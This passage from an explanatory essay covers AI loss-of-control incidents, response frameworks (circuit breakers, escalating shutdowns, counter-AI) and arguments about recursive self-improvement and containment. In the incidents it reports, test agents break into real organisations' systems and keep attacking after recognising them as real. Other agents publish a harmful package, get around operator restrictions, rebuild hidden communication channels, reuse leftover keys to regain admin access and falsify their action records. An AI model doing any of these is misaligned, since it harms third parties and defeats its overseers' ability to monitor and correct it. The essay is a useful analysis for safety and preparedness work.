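OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July they had found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April, at least twelve weeks before. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

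The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and gained access to a database. In its written reasoning, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped without intervention after identifying the target as real.

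| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 13 July | Most agents stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own network | 13 July | 19 July | 20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and removed the agents' access |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attack | April or later | 24 July | By 23 July | Apparently the end of the test runs |
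| Claude Mythos 5's package | April or later | 24 July | About an hour after publication | PyPI removed the package automatically |
| Research model's attack | April or later | 24 July | During the test run | The model stopped by itself |

Anthropic points out that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. Only one of the five incidents ended because the developer noticed the process and intervened.

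### Why the response came late

OpenAI's security staff had enough alarms before the break-in at Hugging Face. One came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it understood roughly what the agents were doing but did not think it was serious enough to stop a test. Another team had seen signs in May, but that information did not reach the leaders who handled the failure in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

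A year earlier, the research organisation RAND had warned of this kind of gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. It recommended that developers agree on procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. It also called for protection for employees who disclose problems.

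OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule, under which staff should pause the activity that set off a most-severe alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm on 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if somebody had classed the alarm as that severe. Agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. More than half of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face happened on a single day, an average of at least six a minute. At that rate, a half-hour delay would have allowed about 180 more.

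Software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works may speed up detection. OpenAI had such monitors but had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done. Agents whose reasoning looks different might be harder to catch.

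Operators cannot rely on victims to raise the alarm either. Hugging Face, a technology company with AI tools for analysing attacks, noticed the intruders within about two days, but two of the organisations that Claude attacked learned of the attacks only when Anthropic contacted them.

### Did the attack sustain itself?

None of these incidents was self-sustaining in the strict sense. OpenAI had started the agents, paid for their computing and given each of them a limited budget. An agent would have a k above zero only if it started other agents that could start more in turn. The companies' accounts don't describe any agent doing this, and the package that Mythos 5 published apparently did not spread beyond the fifteen systems that ran it.

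Participation in the attack did, however, spread from agent to agent. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, a doubling about every half hour. Three hours after that, 76 had posted, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The attack spread quickly among the agents it could reach, but it could not create new ones.

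Rebuilding the service had little effect because, although OpenAI had erased the old messages, it was still giving persistent agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate. The first agents in the new tests started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again about twenty hours later. The remedy was to close off the source, as with monkeypox in the 1980s, when new human cases kept coming from animals. OpenAI did this only when it stopped the tests and shut down the models.

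OpenAI would have lost this option if an agent had been able to run on other people's computers. The laboratory experiments on self-replication suggest that models can already perform many of the steps needed to do so, but in July everything still depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off.

### When regaining control is extremely costly or impossible

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international group of experts, counts an event as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July attack does not meet this definition. OpenAI had to rebuild systems and interrupt its research, but its staff regained control within days of recognising the problem.

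Definitions of loss of control vary, which makes it harder to agree on when an emergency has begun. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and places twelve scenarios on a scale by how severe they are and how hard they would be to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The 2026 incidents would probably count as deviations.

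*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a plan on whether recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be extremely costly, people need to know how to contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless once the event has begun. People can only change conditions beforehand so that recovery from the same event would be possible, though extremely costly. Humanity might survive an event from which it could not recover, but in a world it no longer controlled.

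### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher divides recoverable loss-of-control events into accidental and adversarial cases. In an accidental case, no AI system is trying to escape control. For example, many trading systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI too heavily to turn it off. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it.

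He recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases. These automatically interrupt a process and are easy to reset, like rules that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly or rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the system, on the same principle as the safety rods in Chicago Pile-1.

An adversary could adapt to a measure that resets quickly, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation for adversarial cases. Officials would approve increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The steps target what an AI system needs to operate, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He divides the measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause.

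| Class | Extent | Accidental cases | Adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic off switches, limits on speed, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency orders to shut down AI across whole sectors, division of national networks | Shutdown of networks and data centres, coordinated between countries |
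| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

The response to the July attack was in class 0. It is harder to decide whether the case was accidental or adversarial. The agents were trying to pass a test, and impossible tasks and a shared service caused much of their behavior. But they also worked around OpenAI's restrictions, rebuilt their message board and researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. In Gruetzemacher's framework, an accidental process should stop when people break the connections between the systems, but the agents made new connections after OpenAI broke the existing ones on 5 July.

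Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap and that he has not explained how responders would tell them apart. His framework also leaves out detection and verification. These are serious gaps, because a wrong diagnosis could lead responders to reset a circuit breaker while an adversary was still active. It would be safer to leave the system disconnected until someone understands the cause, at least if the disconnection does little harm.

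### Removing the threat before lifting the measures

Containment in this framework can leave an AI system intact as long as it can no longer do much. Responders then have to remove the threat before they relax the containment measures, or the process will resume from nearly where it stopped.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system are running and a shutdown eliminates all but 50. If their number doubles every three days, the rate assumed earlier for AI on home devices, then 23 days after the restrictions end it will be back to 10,000. If only one copy survives and keeps copying itself, reaching 10,000 again takes 40 days. Eliminating 49 more copies therefore delays the recovery by only 17 days, while eliminating all 50 would end the process.

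An adversarial system could make the last copies hard to find. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides parts of itself on many home devices and restarts when the news suggests that restrictions are ending. This is speculative, and running a large model across such devices might be very slow. But OpenAI had a simpler version of the problem on 19 July. Agents based on a different model found keys and code left behind by earlier agents that had been stopped, and used them to regain administrator access.

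Verifying that a threat has gone is also difficult. The METR and Redwood investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, many millions of words long. They could not read all the records in the time available, so they analysed them using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model, but could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, all apparently in small experiments. The investigators were studying a finished attack with the developer's cooperation, and responders looking for a hidden system that was still trying to deceive them would have less to rely on.

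Keeping the restrictions in place indefinitely, or replacing all the affected equipment, would give more certainty. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would choose either option unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. He suggests instead that computers restart in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them.

### A counter-AI, an internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse

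In a 2025 study that Gruetzemacher draws on, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three ways of stopping an AI system that had already spread around the world: using other AI systems against it, shutting down the internet, or setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude.

One kind of counter-AI would find and delete the rogue system. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread rapidly through computers and compete with the rogue system for processing power, which might slow it down or reveal its location. Nobody has shown that either would work, and Vermeer is not sure that digital vermin could compete successfully. Gruetzemacher says the first kind might need to be as unconstrained as its target, in which case people would be releasing a second AI system that they might be unable to stop. He thinks these tools would be more useful for removing a system that is already contained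 than for containing one, because they cannot quickly cut off a system's power or network connections.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI system from coordinating or reaching new machines, but copies already running could continue. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. A partial shutdown would be easier, but the system would probably still spread, as the fast worm did in the *Internet Quarantine* simulations. A shutdown would also disrupt payments and deliveries and make it harder for responders to communicate. Responders would need radios, printed instructions and decisions made in advance.

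A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse could disable data centres even if nobody could locate the AI system, but it would also hit hospitals, water supplies and the equipment needed for repairs. Nobody could reverse it after a false alarm. Gruetzemacher places it in class 2, where he expects the disruption of medical care, food and water to affect billions of people.

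All three options become less attractive the more widely a system has spread. A targeted response requires knowing where the system is, and indiscriminate responses harm the people they are meant to protect. An early response could avoid this choice. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period after an escape when a capable system still depends on a few identifiable computers, and cutting those off might be enough.

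### Limiting what a system can reach

The other way to make containment easier is to give AI systems less access from the start. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, argue that this is practical even though nobody knows exactly which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Developers and users can decide where to deploy a system, what tools and connections it has, and what it may do with them.

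For each tool an AI system might use, operators should ask whether the task requires it and consider every action it would make possible, including harmful ones. They should then grant only the permissions the task needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Systems in power grids, armed forces or AI research need particular care, because a failure there could spread to other systems.

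OpenAI's package service shows both why this advice is useful and why it is hard to follow. In May the agents set up their first message board without needing a security flaw. OpenAI had given them a shared login for fetching software, and it also let them leave files for one another. Restricting the login would have removed their easiest way to communicate, but in July they found another, through a feature that nobody had considered a means of communication. Developers cannot easily list every action that a tool makes possible when the system using it may find some they don't know about.

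Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access. An AI system that can spend money or change computer settings without asking is more useful than one that has to wait for approval. They think society is therefore likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. A trigger would then be enough to cause one, such as a system pursuing the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, which could happen even in a system with the right goals.

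The conclusion that society will very probably face such a threat eventually depends on this state lasting a long time. The argument includes no estimate of how likely a trigger is, so it gives little basis for predicting when the threat might arise. It is still a reason to limit access even for systems that seem well-behaved, because a well-behaved system can malfunction.

Gruetzemacher proposes limits on what any AI system could do after escaping. Robots might need regular authorisation codes from equipment under human control, and power stations might have physical off switches that no computer could override. He draws on work by other RAND researchers, who argue that even an extremely capable system cannot get around certain physical and mathematical limits. Such measures are only as strong as their weakest part. In July the agents got past access controls using exposed passwords, stolen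 keys and software flaws, without having to break the encryption itself.

### Would anyone authorise a shutdown in time?

A government will probably wait to act if the threat is uncertain but its own response would certainly cause harm. By the time the threat is undeniable, the AI system may have spread too far for a shutdown to work. RAND's researchers warn that containment may also fail if a system gains control of many resources before anyone detects it.

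Gruetzemacher replies that societies can make shutdowns less harmful. If they have stored food and medicines, backup power and plans for governing without the internet, leaders will be more willing to act. He calls this resilience, using the word more broadly than *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* does, because he includes making a shutdown a usable response. He thinks resilience might even deter an AI system from trying to take control, although this would require the system to weigh risks as he expects.

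How much time this gains depends on how leaders decide. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the measures would cause. If the incident's damage doubles in a time T, making a shutdown m times less harmful brings the decision forward by

T × log₂(m).

Preparations that made a shutdown ten times less harmful would therefore gain 3.3 doubling times. That is ten days if the damage doubles every three days, but about three hours if it doubles every 53 minutes, as the number of AI agents did in Palisade's simulator. Under this rule, such preparations are valuable against slow processes but add little time against fast ones.

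Leaders could act earlier if they compared the damage a shutdown would cause with the future damage it would prevent, rather than with the damage so far. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, D the future damage a successful shutdown would prevent, and C the damage the shutdown would cause. A shutdown is worthwhile if p × s × D is greater than C. If D is 100 times C and s is 50 per cent, leaders should act once p exceeds 2 per cent. Halving C lowers this threshold to 1 per cent. But waiting for better evidence may reduce s, so a shutdown can become less worthwhile even as leaders become more certain of the threat.

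These calculations assume that people hold back because of what they would lose by acting. In June, OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping a single test, but the staff on call advised against it because they did not see the danger. Once OpenAI and Anthropic recognised what had happened, both stopped their tests within about a day. Stored food would not have helped them recognise the danger sooner, but clear rules for interpreting alarms might have.

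Automatic measures avoid the delay, but they can also go off by mistake. A trigger that gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 would give one about every 27 years, which is far too often for a device that shuts down a country's electricity. Gruetzemacher accepts automatic shutdowns on this scale only in extreme circumstances, such as when an AI system has damaged people's ability to respond. Even a monthly false alarm would do little harm if it stopped only a single test in a data centre. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases in its own systems.

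## Would AI self-improvement sustain itself, and where would it stop?

Planning a response to an escaped AI system is easier if its abilities stay much the same during the response. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help develop more capable ones, could change those abilities within months or even weeks. How far and fast the process would go depends on whether each improvement speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down.

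### Good's argument of 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good described the process in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

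Many later quotations leave out this condition, although it matters a great deal for containment. Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. That could work only if the first machine was already cooperative, so its makers would have to ensure its cooperation before the explosion began.

His argument also lacks a step. A machine slightly better than its designers can presumably design a slightly better successor, but the gains might shrink each time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky examines this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the missing premise, which is that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that a machine can design. If each gain were instead half as large as the one before, a first improvement of 10 per cent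 would lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, for a total improvement of about 21 per cent.

### Comparing self-improvement to a uranium pile

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to Chicago Pile-1. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells how Fermi's team brought the pile's multiplication factor, k, to 1.0006. The chain reaction could not have sustained itself at 0.9994. Anyone who expected the 57th layer to behave like the 56th would have been badly mistaken, and Yudkowsky thought AI researchers might make a similar mistake by extrapolating from systems that could not yet sustain their own improvement.

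In 2013 he described three possible outcomes in these terms. If k is well below 1, the outcome is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, the return on research effort might grow only with the logarithm of the effort. A machine that invests 1,000 units then gains 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises its next return only to 6.915. Later returns hardly rise.

If k is slightly above 1, AI systems gradually take over more of the world's research, and economic growth speeds up while people still have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. The third outcome resembles prompt criticality, where a reactor's chain reaction sustains itself without the delayed neutrons that would otherwise slow it down. An AI system might reinvest its gains by rewriting its own software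 or getting access to more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy. One fission is much like another, but a program cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new improvement each time. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate where the threshold was, and nobody understands AI that well. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that even Fermi depended on having no surprises. If some unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the power increased, nobody could have inserted the cadmium in time.

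### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected that economies are already full of loops in which one kind of progress speeds up another. A larger population produces more inventions, and cheaper transport allows larger industries. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the exchange, he writes that these loops usually add up to exponential growth. Overall growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. A model in which two factors accelerate each other and nothing holds them back can easily predict infinite growth, but the real loop would have to be strong enough to overcome everything the model leaves out.

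Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team invented the computer mouse and pioneered hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone, but his team did not become radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community.

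Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team makes a tool 50 per cent better, but the tool accounts for only 5 per cent of the team's performance, the team becomes 2.5 per cent better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half the team's performance, the gain is 25 per cent. Engelbart could make text easier to edit, but he could not improve the brains that accounted for most of his team's performance. An AI system might be able to improve its equivalent of those brains.

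Hanson put the probability that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent. They disagree largely about how much of the work of improving AI the AI does itself. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a self-improvement loop can be too weak to sustain itself, but it is less informative about a system that does nearly all the research.

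### Growth that is faster than exponential

The pile comparison is also misleading above the threshold. In Chicago Pile-1, k depended on the arrangement of uranium, graphite and cadmium, and hardly at all on the number of neutrons, so that number grew exponentially. In self-improvement, capability affects its own rate of growth. A closer comparison is the Chernobyl reactor, where a rise in power could raise k.

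Economists often describe this with the equation

dA/dt = c × A^r.

A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and c is a constant. The returns parameter, r, determines how strongly present capability speeds further progress. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table gives examples in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold increase | Kind of growth |
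|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,020 years | linear |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | about 75 years | faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 40 months | infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | just under 24 months | infinite after 24 months |

Unlike a chain reaction, which dies out when k is below 1, AI capability keeps growing when r is below 1, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is above 1, that rate rises.

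Toby Ord, who had earlier co-written *Probing the Improbable*, explains where r comes from in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The derivation starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and so produce less than twice as much. The exponent β is above 0 because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones are harder to find.

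Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power, C, the amount of AI labour is C × A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers help more than the harder ideas hurt.

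For example, if λ is 0.7, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies their output by about 1.6. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15 per cent with every doubling of efficiency. If β is 1, r is 0.7, and the growth rate falls by about 19 per cent with every doubling. These values are illustrative, and Ord does not estimate r.

Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than intelligence. He thinks it may still be a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a large number of AI systems doing research might be no better than today's systems at some kinds of work, however efficiently they ran.

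### How the generation time prevents infinite growth

When r is above 1, the equation predicts that capability will become infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, because something would stop the process first. He also shows that the prediction depends on two questionable features of the model.

One assumption is that the growth rate depends on a fixed power of capability. If each AI researcher's contribution instead rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, the equation becomes dA/dt = c × A × log A. Capability then grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date.

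More importantly, the equation also treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date unless the time each step takes, called the generation time, shrinks towards zero, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

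Ord takes an early example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI who described it in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, each doubling halves the time until the next one. Suppose the first step takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

although there are infinitely many steps. If each step doubles capability, or even adds the same fixed amount, capability grows without limit as the end of the second year approaches.

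If no step can take less than a month, perhaps because a training run takes that long, the steps take 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on. Their sum no longer converges, so the asymptote disappears. If each step doubles capability, growth eventually becomes exponential, with capability doubling every month.

That is still extremely fast. The next table shows how much capability grows in three years with different minimum generation times.

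| Shortest possible step | Steps completed in three years | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| 3 months | 8 | 256-fold |
| 1 month | 17 | about 131,000-fold |
| none | no limit | infinite after two years |

The generation time must also shrink fast enough. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

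Ord expects a self-improvement process to go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and capability eventually levels off.

### Is the loop sustaining itself now?

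Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on what the term means. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI progress, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research that needs no people. In the broadest sense, it began years ago, since researchers used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022.

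AI systems now do much more of the routine work of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. The company says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure measures the amount of code rather than research.

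The tasks that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). That is 5 if AI does 80 per cent of the work, 10 if it does 90 per cent, and 100 if it does 99 per cent. If coding is half the work, instant coding would at most double the pace. The formula also implies that the largest acceleration would come as AI took over the last few tasks.

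A direct test of whether AI models can do AI research gave modest results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which participants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. From interviews with two of the most active contributors, METR estimated that each further one per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. METR calls this cost estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about four percentage points. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions.

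*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers had observed that AI now contributes to research by itself but takes only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves people a lot of work once, but self-improvement requires each harvest to help the robot reach higher branches. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, provides a similar one-time gain. It can make itself faster by processing its own code, but a second pass adds little or nothing. A reply to Hanson in the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses this example to explain why most such loops stall.

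Rapid progress in AI is also weak evidence that the loop sustains itself, because much of that progress depends on investment. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. To test whether the loop could continue without outside input, researchers would need to know how quickly AI would improve with a fixed number of chips and no further human help.

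"The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", the longer paper that METR's summary describes, breaks the loop into separate effects and estimates the strength of each. The least certain effect is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and r depends on this effect. Two of the paper's nine authors call its numbers a loose first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. They also say that AI companies have other relevant data and could release it.

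Better data may not settle whether r is above 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12.4 months when r is 0.95 and 11.6 months when r is 1.05. Measurements of AI progress are probably too noisy to distinguish these cases, but in the standard model only an r of 1.05 leads to an asymptote, about 29 years after the start.

Ord adds that even a clear acceleration would not prove that an asymptote was coming. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but still finite on every later date.

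The choice of measure also makes self-improvement harder to judge. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In principle, it could become infinite if a system never failed at that kind of task, even if the system still could not learn from experience or think creatively. On present evidence, AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that the process would keep its pace without more chips and human researchers.

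### Computing power, experiment time and harder ideas

The main natural limits researchers have proposed each affect a different part of the model. A shortage of computing power limits C. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and better algorithms might reduce only the first need. New chips can also take a long time to develop. Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines.

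Experiments limit how quickly an AI system can complete each round of self-improvement. Improving how a large model learns from its initial training data takes months, while rewriting the software that lets a model use tools can take seconds. These faster changes affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

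β is higher when new ideas are harder to find. Hanson's case for slow progress depends heavily on this limit, since he thinks most innovation comes from many small contributions. In the extreme case, Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, millions of brilliant AI researchers would achieve only a little more than a single one would.

AI capability itself could also reach a ceiling. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. Where no such check exists, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. Silicon chips and neural networks may also have limits, and some outcomes are impossible for any intelligence to predict.

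### Would a natural limit come early enough?

These limits make infinite capability implausible, but safety depends on whether self-improvement would stop before AI systems became too capable to control. Physics gives no reason to expect that it would. Yudkowsky sees nothing special about the human level, because human neurons operate at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and human reasoning has many obvious flaws. Hanson replied that seeing a flaw does not make it easy to fix, just as someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. His objection is a good reason to expect slower progress above the human level, but not to expect progress to stop there.

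A ceiling might also have little effect until AI came close to it. In the usual model of growth towards a limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the limit already reached, so at a tenth of the limit, growth is still 90 per cent as fast as it would be without one. If AI became dangerous at a hundredth of the limit, the ceiling would hardly delay it. A ceiling below the dangerous level would stop AI from ever reaching that level, but nobody knows where either level is.

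A limit on the speed of growth is more useful, because it gives people time to respond. Hanson said during the debate that if an explosion took two years and others noticed it after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Even without secrecy, an observer might see nothing remarkable after a year. In the growth model's example where the steps sum to 24 months, capability has only doubled by then and quadrupled after 18 months, and most of the growth comes in the last few months.

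Growth could also be dangerous without being explosive. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. Ord warns that this could leave safety research and government further behind, and that larger jumps between successive systems would give people fewer chances to learn from moderately capable ones. He also raises the possibility that a single AI with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A natural limit on self-improvement reached several generations later would then come too late to prevent the corruption.

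### Speed limits and enforced pauses

People could impose their own limits on AI self-improvement instead of waiting for natural ones. Ord mentions monitoring, human control over the research, bans on certain methods, caps on monthly capability gains, and mandatory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

A compulsory pause between generations would work like a natural minimum generation time. Suppose the shortest possible step is one month, but a rule requires at least three months between systems. In the earlier example, this reduces growth over three years from about 131,000-fold to 256-fold. The rule would be simple to state and leave time for testing. But it would not limit the size of each step, so a developer could make larger changes less often. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a new system, since new tools can make an existing model more capable without retraining.

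A monthly speed limit would avoid the problem of larger steps. If capability could rise by at most 5 per cent a month, it could grow by at most about 80 per cent a year, however many steps that took. But nobody agrees on how to measure capability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. The scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A limit of 5 per cent a month could therefore be strict on one scale and lax on another.

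Generation times are easier to measure, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report theirs. The interval between systems can shrink before the improvements become dramatic, so falling generation times could give a warning that capability scores might miss, though a fall would not prove that an explosion had begun.

Deliberate limits, unlike natural ones, can also be evaded. A developer who wants to go faster cannot change how hard the remaining ideas are to find, but might break a rule or move the work to another country. Yudkowsky argued that a capable AI system might also try to get around a limit on its growth, whereas a heap of uranium does not try to push out the cadmium rod inserted into it.

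## The argument that a superintelligent system cannot be contained

A limit on self-improvement works only if the AI system cannot get around it. Some researchers think no limit would hold against a superintelligent system. Their argument has three premises:

1. The system would have reason to resist the limits people placed on it.
2. It would find flaws in those limits that their designers had missed.
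3. People could not undo the first serious failure.

People who make this argument conclude that nobody can rely on containment, so the system must be safe before anyone runs it. Norbert Wiener drew the same conclusion in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. I. J. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile would also have to hold from the start.

The argument matters even if its premises are uncertain. If each of the three has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 per cent, which is far too high for anyone to rely on containment alone. The stronger claim that containment is impossible requires all three to be nearly certain.

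### Yudkowsky and Soares on reactors and space probes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent system cannot be contained. They believe that one built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

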